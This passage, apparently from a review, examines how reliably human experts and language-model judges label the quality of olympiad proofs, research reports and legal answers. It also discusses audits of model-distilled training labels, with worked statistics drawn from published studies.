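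### A label for every step

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) also avoided planted errors in *Hard2Verify*, because such errors may not resemble the mistakes models make on their own. A team of 52 annotators labelled the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad-level problems, marking each step as correct or incorrect. Thirty-five of the annotators had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Every solution then went through three rounds of review to resolve disagreements.

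The annotators followed a strict rule that a step is incorrect if it contains an error or depends on an earlier error. In the example from their instructions, the first step states that 1 + 1 = 3, and the second adds 5 to get 8. The second step is also incorrect because it uses the result of the first, even though 3 + 5 = 8. When a solution relied on "a similar argument" for a new case, annotators had to verify that the argument applied to that case.

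This rule removes any debate about partial credit, but it means one disagreement can affect many labels. If two annotators differ on whether step 3 of a ten-step proof is valid, and every later step relies on it, they will differ on eight of the ten labels. Counting by whole solutions avoids this problem and gives a much lower measure of quality. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were free of errors.

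Pandit and colleagues describe the labels that resulted from the reviews but don't report how often reviewers overturned earlier labels. Their procedure is a good model for producing careful labels, but the paper therefore provides little evidence of how reliable one annotator would be alone. Even agreement after review would not measure this, because someone who checks an existing label is less independent than someone who grades from scratch. The annotators could also consult language models, which makes their labels slightly less independent of the models that the benchmark tests.

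### How model graders compare

On pass/fail verdicts, the best model judge was about as good as the experts. GPT-5 matched the human verdict on 89.3% of 292 test proofs from *The Open Proof Corpus*, and on 90.8% when it took the majority of five attempts. Experts agreed with each other on 90.4% of all the double-graded proofs, which are a different set, and the margins of error are around three points. These are all rates of agreement between fallible judges. If the human verdicts are 95% accurate and GPT-5's errors are independent of theirs, its accuracy on a single attempt is about (0.893 − 0.05) / 0.9 = 94%.

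Weaker judges were much worse than their scores suggest. Only 36% of the test proofs were correct, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 64%, more than GPT-4.1's 61.4%. Accuracy also depended on the type of proof. On 560 proofs from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, GPT-5 fell to 83.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 85.4% to 70.9%. Three of the four models that judged their own proofs were less accurate on those than on other models' proofs. OpenAI's o3, for example, was right about 77% of its own proofs and 85–88% of those by three other models. Using the same model to write and label proofs is therefore likely to make the labels less accurate.

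The gap between models and experts is wider on the seven-point scale. The table shows results from *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* for the 48 solutions with planted errors. A positive bias means the grades are too high. The models had the same marking scheme and reference solutions as the experts.

| | Weighted kappa | Same grade | Average difference (points) | Average bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
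| Two experts, compared with each other | 0.76 | 58% | 0.62 | ±0.08 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.63 | 38% | 1.38 | −0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 29% | 1.51 | +0.96 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | 36% | 1.62 | +1.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 17% | 3.10 | +3.06 |

No model reached a kappa of 0.70, which specialists in educational testing treat as acceptable for automated scoring. Without the marking scheme and reference solution, the best kappa was 0.53. If anything, the comparison favors the models, because their kappas measure agreement with the grade the experts settled on together, which should be less noisy than one expert's first opinion. Most of the models also graded too generously, while the experts' differences almost cancelled out.

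Giving a model the marking scheme did not always improve its grading. GPT-5 mini graded one solution, which the experts had given 1 point, sixteen times with the scheme and sixteen times without it. Without the scheme, the average grade was 2.9, and the model wrote that a key inequality had no clear derivation. With it, the model gave 7 points every time and described the same inequality as "clear and valid". Smaller models probably match the wording of a proof against the items in the scheme instead of checking whether the argument holds. GPT-5 mini and two other small or mid-range models had a lower kappa with the scheme than without it.

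Repeated grading barely helped Gemini 3 Pro, whose kappa stayed at 0.45 when the researchers took the most common of sixteen grades. When the model instead wrote the strongest case it could for each grade from 0 to 7, then rated how well the proof supported each case, kappa rose to 0.63 and the bias fell from about 1.4 points to 0.3. Arguing for low grades apparently made the model give more weight to the proof's flaws, although it still fell short of the experts.

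Pandit and colleagues found that models were similarly generous when labeling steps. GPT-5 accepted 94% of the correct steps and caught 79% of the incorrect ones. GPT-4.1 accepted 98% of the correct steps but caught only 14% of the incorrect ones. It still agreed with the annotators on 63% of all steps because most steps were correct. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equality at a single point and then claimed that it held in general. The annotators rejected the step, but Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted it without mentioning the problem.

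Model graders thus typically fail by overlooking errors, which was also the main cause of disagreement between the human judges. If subtle errors are hard for both, experts and models will often miss the same ones, and the 94% estimate for GPT-5 is probably too high.

### Why good averages can hide bad grades

Luong and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an automatic grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The grader took the problem, a reference solution, grading guidelines and the proof, and assigned the proof 7, 6, 1 or 0 points. They compared each model's average grade with the average from human experts. Across 14 models, the correlation was 0.96 on a basic set of 30 problems and 0.93 on an advanced set of 30. Across 170 internal systems from their work towards the 2025 IMO, it was 0.87 on the advanced set.

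A grader can reach such correlations while being quite unreliable on single proofs. Suppose its grade is typically off by 2 points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Over 30 proofs most of this cancels, and the average is off by about 2 / √30 = 0.37 points, or 5.2% of the available marks. If the models' true averages have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the correlation is

20 / √(20² + 5.2²) = 0.97

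If the models' scores are closer together, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the same grader's correlation drops to 0.89. The correlation therefore depends heavily on how much the models differ. Expert scores for the 14 models on the basic set ranged from 12% to 89%. The internal systems may have been more alike, which would be enough to explain the lower figure of 0.87, though Luong and colleagues don't say why it fell.

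The automatic grader also tended to give too many points, which correlation does not measure, and its errors on single proofs could be large. One flawed solution inferred that B was at least C because a quantity A was at least B and at least C. The human grader gave it 0 points, while the automatic grader repeated the faulty step as if it were valid. Another solution took an unexpected approach to a geometry problem and left a condition out of a lemma. The human grader saw that the condition was easy to supply and gave 6 points, while the automatic grader gave 0 because the lemma was false as written. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in an average, but each of these would be a seriously wrong training label.

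In a separate test, Luong and colleagues had models classify 1,000 individual expert-graded proofs as correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect. The best model, o3, chose the expert's category 54% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. This result contrasts with the high correlations partly because the models had no reference solutions or guidelines in this test, and partly because the grades were not averaged. Luong and colleagues therefore relied on human experts for their main results, and recommend using the automatic grader to supplement human verification wherever individual grades have to be right.

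### Proofs that a computer can check

When someone can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, neither experts nor models need to label its correctness. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend.

Lean does not grade clarity, so a reader may learn nothing from a certified proof about why the result is true. It also can't assess an argument that nobody has formalised, so a reader still has to judge proofs that exist only in prose. *The Open Proof Corpus* reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro proved about 83% of a set of Putnam problems in ordinary language, while the best dedicated model for formal proofs proved less than 19%. Formal methods have advanced a great deal since then.

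## How often experts agree about reports and legal work

Experts can rarely settle a dispute about a research report or a legal memo by pointing to one faulty step, as they often can with a proof. Researchers mostly assess the reliability of expert labels for such texts by comparing different experts' labels.

### Research reports

Hwang and colleagues hired five experts, four in computer science and one in mathematics, to rank reports that six research systems had written on real computer science questions. Two experts ranked three reports on each of 200 questions, which gave 600 pairs of reports with two labels each. The experts followed their own preferences and could declare ties. The two experts gave the same label to 55.0% of the pairs.

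Most of the disagreements involved a tie. Hwang and colleagues report that agreement rises to 82.9% if a pair earns half credit when only one expert calls it a tie. That can't be quite right, because half credit on every disputed pair would add only 22.5 points. The figure does fit full credit, which would mean that one expert saw a tie where the other saw a winner on about 28% of pairs, and the two chose opposite winners on about 17%.

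In other studies too, people seem to disagree more often about whether a difference is large enough to matter than about which text is better. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of model answers, and in 63% of their disagreements, one annotator called a tie and another picked a winner. The share for the research reports is 62% if the full-credit reading is correct. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people comparing research ideas gave the same label only 44% of the time but chose opposite winners only 10% of the time. These disagreements still matter for training, because one expert may label a pair a tie when another sees a clear winner.

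The study also compared the experts' labels with scores from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each score averages four measures: how many of the expected points a report covers, how much of it addresses the question, how many claims have full support from their citations, and how many citations support the claims they accompany. A report won a pair if its score was higher by more than a set margin, and smaller gaps counted as ties. These outcomes matched the experts' labels on 51.6% of pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and on between 51.5% and 57.1% with five other model setups.

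Hwang and colleagues conclude that the model agrees with experts about as well as the experts agree with each other, and the two percentages are close. The pairs on which both experts gave the same label are a better test, because careless mistakes and matters of taste should be rarer there. The model score matched the shared label on only 62.4% of those pairs.

Much of the disagreement between the model score and the experts came from one system, a commercial research assistant called Elicit. The model score ranked its reports second of the six, while the experts ranked them fifth. Without Elicit, the model score matched the experts on 58.9% of pairs, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings of systems rose from 0.40 to 0.70. The researchers had put all the reports into one format to hide which system wrote them, and they suspect that this made Elicit's reports harder to read, in which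 case the experts' judgments partly reflected the reformatting.

Agreement also depends on which systems are in the comparison:

| Systems compared | Experts with each other | Model score with experts |
|---|---|---|
| The two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| The three best | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| One good, one middling, one poor | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| The best and the worst | 73.1% | 83.7% |

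With the same experts and the same scoring method, the model looks much worse than a second expert in the first row and clearly better in the last. Part of the rise in the lower rows may come from selection, because the researchers used these experts' own rankings to decide which systems were best and worst. Even so, the table gives a reason not to compare agreement figures across benchmarks. Other benchmarks of research reports show 68% to 84% agreement between experts, often with only three or four systems, and their experts may be no more consistent than these five. The first row is the most relevant for choosing between two strong systems, and there the model score is of little use.

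### Does closer expertise raise agreement?

In two smaller experiments, Hwang and colleagues found that the model score agreed less with experts who knew the topic better, although deeper knowledge might be expected to make labels more reliable and so increase agreement with a good model. In the first experiment, four experts chose questions close to their own fields, and the model score matched their judgments on 65.0% of 60 pairs from 20 questions. In the second, all five experts wrote questions on topics they knew intimately, often from their own research, and judged the reports on them. The model score matched their judgments on 57.3% of 75 pairs from 25 questions.

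Hwang and colleagues take this to mean that a model can estimate how a general researcher would judge a report but can't yet reproduce a specialist's judgment. This is plausible, because a specialist may notice that a report leaves out an important paper or repeats a claim that the field has abandoned. Neither problem is visible in the text itself.

The samples are too small to establish this difference, though. The rates come from 39 matches out of 60 pairs and 43 out of 75. The 7.7-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 16 points, even if every pair is treated as independent. The true margin is wider, because each ranking yields three pairs that share the same reports and expert. Detecting a gap of this size reliably would take more than 600 pairs in each group.

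Besides depth of expertise, the two experiments differed in their questions, and the second added the mathematician and replaced Elicit with another system. The result was reversed when experts marked irrelevant passages, with the model matching deep experts more often (54.7%) than near-experts (43.3%). Because only one expert judged each report, the study doesn't show whether deep experts agree with one another more than near-experts do.

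A follow-up gives the authors' reading better support. They took 20 reports with especially large disagreements and showed the experts 151 places where they had disagreed with the model about relevance, along with the model's reasons where available. The experts could keep their answer, switch to the model's, or call the difference subjective. Near-experts switched more often, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective. This pattern would be unlikely by chance alone (p = 0.004).

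In the follow-up, experts in both groups insisted on their own answer only 15–17% of the time. Some may have deferred to a fluent explanation, but the experts evidently did not feel strongly about many of their original labels.

### Legal answers with a built-in order

Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to their 30 legal tasks, prompting it for excellent, good or intermediate work on six qualities, including depth of analysis, precision and judgment. Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience judged the answers. On some tasks, they compared three answers, one from each level, in pairs and chose the better answer in each pair. On others, they scored three answers against a rubric that legal experts had written for the task.

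The pairwise choices recovered the intended order far better than the rubric scores did. Yang and colleagues pooled all the lawyers' judgments on each task and compared the resulting order with the intended one using Spearman's rank correlation. With three levels, the correlation is 1 when the orders match exactly and 0.5 when two neighbours are swapped. It averaged 0.908 for pairwise choices and 0.150 for rubric scores over the 30 tasks.

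Rubrics did badly partly because two answers from different levels received the same points on a given criterion about three quarters of the time. Different rubrics might have done better, so the result is stronger evidence against these rubrics than against rubrics in general.

Single choices were much less reliable than the pooled order. Lawyers picked the answer from the higher level 66.9% of the time. Pooling can explain the difference, because each pair of levels on each task received about 17 choices. If each choice is right 66.9% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. The actual pooled choices put excellent above good on 83% of tasks, good above intermediate on 93%, and excellent above intermediate on 97%.

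The 66.9% comes from deliberately hard comparisons, so it isn't a general measure of how well lawyers judge legal work. The researchers had tried other ways of varying quality, but those gave clearer differences, and they didn't want the comparisons to be trivial. The lawyers also had to pick a winner "even if it feels like a coin toss", so some of their errors are probably cases that the experts on research reports would have called ties.

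Lawyers matched the majority choice of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time, and any two of them agreed 55.3% of the time. These figures measure whether they favoured the same level of quality, because there were 50 versions of each answer and the lawyers almost never compared the same two texts. If every lawyer independently picks the higher level 66.9% of the time, two of them should agree 55.7% of the time (0.669² + 0.331²), which is close to the observed rate. The agreement rate therefore adds almost nothing to the 66.9% figure, and it can't be used to tell whether two lawyers would make the same mistake on the same text.

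#### The effect of length

The better answers were nearly always longer, so always picking the longer one would have recovered the intended order 99.3% of the time, far more often than the lawyers did. The lawyers were therefore not judging by length alone, but it may still have influenced them.

To find out how much, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to repeat 300 comparisons involving an excellent answer. This time the model had rewritten the weaker answer to make it the longer of the two. The lawyers had originally chosen the excellent answer in 70.3% of these comparisons, and now they chose it in 43.7%. A simple model splits the original preference into a part L that goes with length and a part Q that goes with everything else:

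before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Solving these gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points. About 66% of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length (confidence interval about 44% to 94%). Under the model, lawyers would choose the excellent answer only 57% of the time if length were balanced.

The calculation assumes that being longer helps the excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the rewriting changed only the length. The second assumption is doubtful, because a longer legal memo may cover an exception that the shorter one left out, and a lawyer who prefers it for that reason is not biased. The experiment shows that most of the preference varies with length, but it doesn't show whether the lawyers were wrong to prefer longer answers.

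Lawyers with four to seven years of practice chose the higher level 74.3% of the time, while those with twenty years or more did so only 55.7% of the time. The most senior group agreed least with the intended order of anyone in the study, although many clients would trust their opinion most. This group had only seven lawyers, who may have read less carefully or had less patience with long answers.

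#### How the models compared

GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini judged the same pairs as the lawyers. For each task, the researchers compared the ranking implied by each model's choices with the ranking implied by the lawyers' choices. GPT-5.4-mini agreed more closely with the lawyers, with an average rank correlation of 0.611 versus 0.375 for GPT-5.4.

Resembling the lawyers doesn't necessarily make GPT-5.4-mini the better judge. The researchers tried to predict each judge's choices from surface features alone, such as word count, sentence length and the number of headings. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.57 for GPT-5.4, 0.67 for the lawyers and 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini. The smaller model may have resembled the lawyers partly because both responded to the same surface features, which would be a shared error if those features have little to do with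 quality.

Claude Opus 4.8 recovered the intended order in 89.0% of single comparisons, compared with 66.9% for the lawyers. Matching this constructed order shows only that a judge detects the difference the prompts produced, which may not be what makes legal work good, so the result doesn't establish that Claude judges legal work better than lawyers do. An earlier Claude model had written all the answers, and the longer answer was almost always the one designed to be better.

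### Experts and crowdworkers

A study's results may also depend on whom the researchers hire as labellers. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined this with MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six chat models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each comparison. The answers are general chat replies, so the results apply only partly to long-form reasoning, but few datasets have separate labels from two groups for the same items.

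The two experts on an item gave different labels 50.1% of the time. To compare experts with crowdworkers without breaking ties, Jha looked at the 2,885 items on which the two experts agreed and the two crowdworkers agreed. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these items and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. The expert labels and the crowd labels still ranked the six models in the same order.

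The ranking survived mostly because it was short. Replacing the experts with the crowd moved each model's win rate by a few points at most, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The gap between two neighbouring models therefore changed with a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, and they swapped places only if that change was larger than the gap. Six models spread evenly over the observed range of about 20 points are 4 points apart, and each neighbouring pair then has about a 6% chance of swapping. If ten models share the same range, the gaps shrink to 2.2 points and the chance for each pair rises to 20%. With nine such pairs, the chance that at least one swaps is

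1 − 0.80⁹ ≈ 0.87

Jha's more precise figure for the chance of a change of order is 86%, compared with 28% for six models and over 99.9% for twenty. Real leaderboards often have several models with similar scores near the top, which makes a change of order even more likely.

Jha's probabilities are rough. Two of the six models were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha gives them a 38% chance of swapping places. The chance of any change in the ranking must be at least that high, yet Jha's resampling of the data puts it at 28%. The general conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number, because adding models to a fixed score range narrows the gaps between them while the effect of changing the annotators stays the same.

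Jha then compared the labels of three open models, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google, with those of both groups. In comparisons where the model gave the same verdict in both orders, all three matched the crowd's majority more often than the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 points. Across all comparisons, the differences were between 2 and 4 points, and for two of the models they were not clearly different from zero. One possible reason the models were closer to the crowd is that developers often train such models on preferences from paid crowdworkers, but Jha had no training records to test this. In any case, a figure for how often a judge agrees with humans is incomplete unless it specifies which group of humans was used.

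### Noise or different standards

Averaging more labels brings the result closer to the experts' shared standard if their disagreement is noise from applying that standard imperfectly. If the experts hold different standards, the average is a compromise that depends on who took part, and a larger panel makes it more stable but not more correct.

Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) favour the second reading in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*. They studied nine experts who had scored business proposals on six qualities, such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness. Three were language-technology researchers and six worked in the IT industry. Lin and colleagues argue that such experts can apply different but equally reasonable standards, so trying to remove the disagreement loses information about professional judgment.

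The researchers' main evidence is that a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, imitated some experts much more accurately than others. Without any training, it gave the same score as the expert 34% of the time for one expert and 2% for another. Fine-tuning on an expert's past scores raised accuracy from 9% to 46% for one expert and barely changed it for another. When the researchers used a different training method that included an expert's written criteria, accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts. The researchers suggest that experts can't fully put their standards into words.

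These results are consistent with experts applying different standards, but they don't prove it. An expert could also be hard to imitate because they score erratically, or because a small model can't learn their standard from a few examples. Even the gain from 9% to 46% could come partly from the model learning which scores that expert tends to use.

Better evidence comes from systematic differences between people. Hwang and colleagues compared each expert's overall preferences with the same expert's ratings of separate qualities. One expert cared most about whether reports were relevant and complete, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims. Random mistakes would not produce such patterns, although with five experts and a few questions each, some of the differences could be chance.

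*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026) reports an even clearer case. Five researchers in AI for chemistry scored 30 answers from a drug-discovery assistant on four qualities, including whether the assistant had used its abilities to the extent it should. The number of answers marked as falling short on that quality ranged from 1 to 13 across the researchers, who had all read the same definition but evidently understood it differently.

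Noise can also produce effects that look like different standards. Suppose that Jha's experts and crowdworkers share a single standard and that each person picks the better answer 80% of the time, independently. Two people who agree are then right 94% of the time, as in the two-vote filter. An agreeing pair of experts and an agreeing pair of crowdworkers would still name opposite winners on

2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 11%

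of items, which is more than the 9.2% that Jha found. The reversals alone are therefore no proof that experts and crowdworkers want different things. The shifts in win rate are better evidence. Each model appears in roughly 3,500 comparisons, so random errors should move its win rate by only about one point, and the observed standard deviation of 1.9 suggests a modest real difference between the groups.

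*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) offers some support for reading disagreement as noise. It repeats the labelling of short texts from 14 published studies. In the seven studies where people agreed least, their agreement with each other averaged 0.28 on a scale corrected for chance, while nearly all the models agreed with people at between 0.29 and 0.44. A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other if it has learned a standard that they share but apply inconsistently. If people had no common standard, a model would have less to match.

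The most direct way to tell the two explanations apart is to have the same people label the same items again. People who make random mistakes should disagree with their own earlier labels about as often as with other people's, while people with distinctive but stable standards should agree with their own labels much more. Granqvist and colleagues did this on a small scale by showing each researcher five of the questions twice. The researchers gave the same score both times in 82% of cases. Their weighted kappa was 0.69 with their own earlier scores and 0.59 with one another's.

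That gap is modest, which suggests that much of the disagreement between the five researchers was ordinary inconsistency, with different standards adding to it. The estimate rests on only five repeated questions, and the researchers may have remembered their first answers. Agreement also depended on what they were judging. It was good for completeness, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.63, but only 0.12 to 0.27 for relevance, clarity and use of the assistant's abilities. A single statement about whether experts agree is therefore too coarse, even for one set of answers. For a research report, it would make sense to average several experts' opinions on whether it covers the required points, but to keep each expert's opinion on whether it is well focused separate.

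### Missing checks and repeated questions

Most published studies give readers little basis for telling whether annotators disagree because of noise or because they apply different standards. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated free-form text written by models. Only 22% described any procedure for ensuring label quality, and 6% described filtering out poor data, for example with attention checks. 46% gave a figure for agreement between annotators.

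Among papers that stated the number of annotators, the median was three. No paper used a power analysis, which calculates how many judgments a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. Mei and colleagues gave credit for any mention of an item, however brief. Some researchers surely took precautions that they didn't report, but readers can't know that.

Consistent labels were hard to get even in the survey itself. After weeks of training, the three assistants who coded papers matched the lead authors on 81% of yes-or-no questions in a trial on five papers (kappa 0.51), though the questions were fairly factual ones about what a paper reported.

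In the most widely used preference datasets, the same annotator seldom judges an output twice, according to *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether annotations reflect real preferences. When researchers have asked for repeat judgments, people have often contradicted themselves.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called the answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The participants were ordinary users, not experts, but they were judging answers to their own questions, so a lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the changes. The researchers tested their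 reward model only on pairs with a strong preference, which makes the labels less noisy but the test easier.

Lin and colleagues asked experts to score business proposals again after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one. They don't say how many scores they collected, but all three percentages are multiples of one eighth, so there may have been as few as eight. An expert whose score moves from 3 to 4 might also still prefer the same proposal as before when comparing two directly.

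Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeat ratings in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot replies from 1 to 100. They found 683 cases where someone rated the same or nearly the same exchange twice, and in 20% of them the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model at 87 and later at 54.

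Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the two examples to different causes. People have no real preference about a greeting, so the ratings contain no information and should be discarded. The answer about the celebrity can seem fair on one reading and evasive on another, and the rating depends on which reading comes to mind first. A third kind of contradiction comes from misreading the task, which better instructions might prevent. The researchers sorted the cases themselves, mainly by content, so the categories are partly a matter of interpretation. They still show that, besides noise and different standards, contradictions can arise because the person had no settled opinion to report.

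Averaging doesn't always cancel out these contradictions. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful a request to a chatbot would be, the less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The remaining labels were more consistent and, on average, stricter, but Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a reward model trained on them would be better.

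## What experts find when they check distilled labels

To show that a model-labelled dataset is reliable, researchers often have people audit a sample of its labels, but published audits vary widely in how much evidence they provide. In the most detailed one, human checkers overturned about one in seven of the labels that five model judgments had agreed on.

### Reasoning traces

Zhang, Li and colleagues audited TRM-Preference, their filtered dataset of reasoning-trace pairs compared by DeepSeek-V3.2. Three human experts and three other language models independently labelled each of 400 sampled pairs a win, a tie or a loss. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the dataset's labels 90.0% of the time, compared with 86.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 89.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 93.0% for GPT-5.4.

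The researchers tested whether the labels reflected the quality of the reasoning or only DeepSeek-V3.2's stylistic preferences. Models from three other companies mostly made the same choices, which is good evidence against a quirk of that one model. It is weaker evidence against a preference that all such models share, so the rate at which human experts agreed with the labels matters most.

That figure is hard to interpret because it leaves out ties, and the paper doesn't report how many there were. Ties made a large difference in another of its experiments, in which DeepSeek-V3.2 judged 1,497 held-out pairs again from the raw traces, without the diagrams that the labelling pipeline draws of each argument. It chose the same winner for 1,176 pairs and the opposite winner for 89, and it called the other 232 ties. It agreed with its own earlier labels 93% of the time if ties are excluded and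 79% if they count as disagreements.

Zhang, Li and colleagues take the ties to mean that differences in organisation are harder to see in raw text than in the diagrams. The diagrams and their summaries might also exaggerate differences that a reader would hardly notice. The expert audit doesn't report how often the experts saw no difference, which would have helped to decide between these explanations. If they called ties as often as DeepSeek-V3.2 did on the raw traces, they endorsed only about 76% of the labels (0.845 × 0.90).

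The paper also gives one figure for all three experts. It doesn't explain how it combines their verdicts or report how often they agreed with one another, so it is unclear how much of the 10% disagreement comes from wrong labels and how much from the experts' own inconsistency.

Every trace in the dataset ended in a correct answer, so the audit can't show whether the judge would detect an error that makes the answer wrong. The experts also followed the same protocol as the judge, so the audit tests whether the labels follow from the criteria but not whether those criteria are the right ones for good reasoning. The criteria penalise reopened questions, filler and checks that don't advance the argument, and a mathematician who likes to see a result verified twice might prefer the trace the judge rejected.

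It also doesn't cover the reward model trained on these labels. If that model matches 88.6% of its teacher's labels and experts match 90%, the model could agree with the experts on anywhere from 79% to 99% of pairs. If the model's disagreements with the teacher are unrelated to the experts', that figure would be about 81%.

### A student that agreed with a person more than its teacher did

A distilled model can match human judgment better than the labels it learned from do. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) studied language models that answer questions by searching for documents and reasoning about them. The researchers wanted a cheap way to tell whether the reasoning used the documents it had just received. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled 27,000 excerpts yes or no, and the researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on 24,000 of them.

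On the other 3,000, the student agreed with its teacher, Claude, 89.9% of the time. Claude repeated its own labels only 92.0% of the time, so the student had little left to learn by imitating it. One author then labelled 100 excerpts by hand. The teacher matched 85 of these labels (kappa 0.699) and the student matched 91 (kappa 0.819).

This could happen if some of the teacher's mistakes are random, as in the simulation by Richie, Grover and Tsui, but the evidence for it here is weak. If the student and teacher differed on about 10 of the 100 excerpts, as their usual agreement implies, the student must have agreed with the author on eight of those and the teacher must have agreed with the author on the other two. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would happen about 11% of the time. The student's 91% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 84%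 to 95%.

A bigger concern is that the checker was an author, who knows what the labels are for and may read the instructions as the project intended, where an outsider would read them differently. The instructions were loose. The paper defines faithful reasoning as a valid synthesis, summary or deduction from the retrieved documents, but the prompt asked Claude only whether the reasoning "considers" them.

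One example in the paper involved a question about Louisa Goldman's husband. The retrieved text named Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman as the parents of a banker, and the model discussed that text but concluded that it contained nothing about her husband. The researchers call this reasoning unfaithful, even though it plainly considered the documents. High agreement on whether reasoning considered the documents therefore doesn't show that the labels capture the stricter idea of faithfulness.

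### Unanimous labels that failed an audit

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their labels much more strictly in *ProofVerifier*. They needed data to train a model that marks proofs correct or incorrect. DeepSeek-R1 judged each proof three times, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged it once each. The researchers kept only the proofs on which all five verdicts agreed.

The researchers then audited the proofs in groups. The proofs in each group came from the same source of problems, were produced by the same method and were written by the same model. Proofs made in the same way tend to contain the same kinds of mistakes, so a judge that is wrong about one is likely to be wrong about others in the group. People checked a sample of each group in three rounds, with the sample growing from about 0.5% to about 2.5% of the proofs. The unanimous labels had to match the human verdicts at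 least 75% of the time in the first round, 80% in the second and 90% in the third. The researchers threw out any group that failed a round.

Only 18 of the 30 groups passed the audit, with an average agreement of 94.3%. Without the audit, all 30 groups would have been included. Across them, the checkers upheld 562 of 657 unanimous labels, or 86%. They upheld 94% in the groups that passed and 72% in those that failed. In the worst group, they overturned 9 of 18 labels.

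Unanimity among five judgments was therefore not enough in 12 of the 30 groups, and the failures were not spread evenly:

| How the proof came about | Groups that passed | Unanimous labels upheld |
|---|---|---|
| A model wrote it from scratch | 8 of 10 | 216 of 238 (91%) |
| A model reworded a reference proof | 6 of 9 | 176 of 203 (87%) |
| A model filled in key steps cut from a reference proof | 4 of 11 | 170 of 216 (79%) |

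In the last row, most of the text comes from an expert's proof, and any error is a local gap or an unjustified step. Yang, Wang and colleagues describe such errors as harder to notice and closer to the ones people make. So the model labels were least reliable on the proofs that most resemble plausible human work. Discarding the failed groups kept those labels out of the training data, but it also removed many of the subtle errors that a verifier needs to learn about.

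The results also varied with the model that wrote the proofs. Eight of the nine groups of proofs by DeepSeek-R1 passed, compared with one of the six by Gemini 2.5 Flash. A single audit of the pooled labels would have given a figure of 86% without showing any of these differences.

#### Verdicts that were too harsh

The model graders in earlier sections mostly erred by giving too much credit, but the distilled labels more often gave too little. The checkers upheld 91% of the unanimous "correct" verdicts but only 79% of the unanimous "incorrect" ones. In the groups that failed, they overturned 49 of 116 "incorrect" verdicts (42%).

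The prompt may explain this. Its instructions were to fail a proof for a defect in any of four areas, including non-standard notation and a final answer that could be simpler. If the checkers were more forgiving about notation, all five judgments would be wrong for the same reason. The paper doesn't analyse the overturned verdicts, so this is only a guess.

Base rates probably also contributed. When GPT-5-mini reworded reference solutions to USA Mathematical Olympiad problems, the checkers upheld all 14 unanimous "correct" verdicts but only 4 of the 13 "incorrect" ones. A reworded reference solution is usually still correct, so most "incorrect" verdicts on these proofs will be wrong unless the judges are very accurate.

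#### How far to trust the 94.3%

The figure for the accepted groups is probably a little too high, because it comes from the same checks that were used to select them. Each group's sample had about 22 unanimous proofs on average. With a sample of that size, a group whose labels were really 85% correct would meet the final 90% threshold about a third of the time, and one whose labels were 92% correct would miss it about a quarter of the time. Checking a fresh sample from the accepted groups would have given an unbiased estimate.

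For a group that barely passes, the researchers calculate with 90% confidence that its labels match human verdicts more than 79.1% of the time. This guaranteed rate is below the average, but they call it acceptable for large-scale training. Their rule also required at least 30 checked proofs per group, but ten groups had between 22 and 29.

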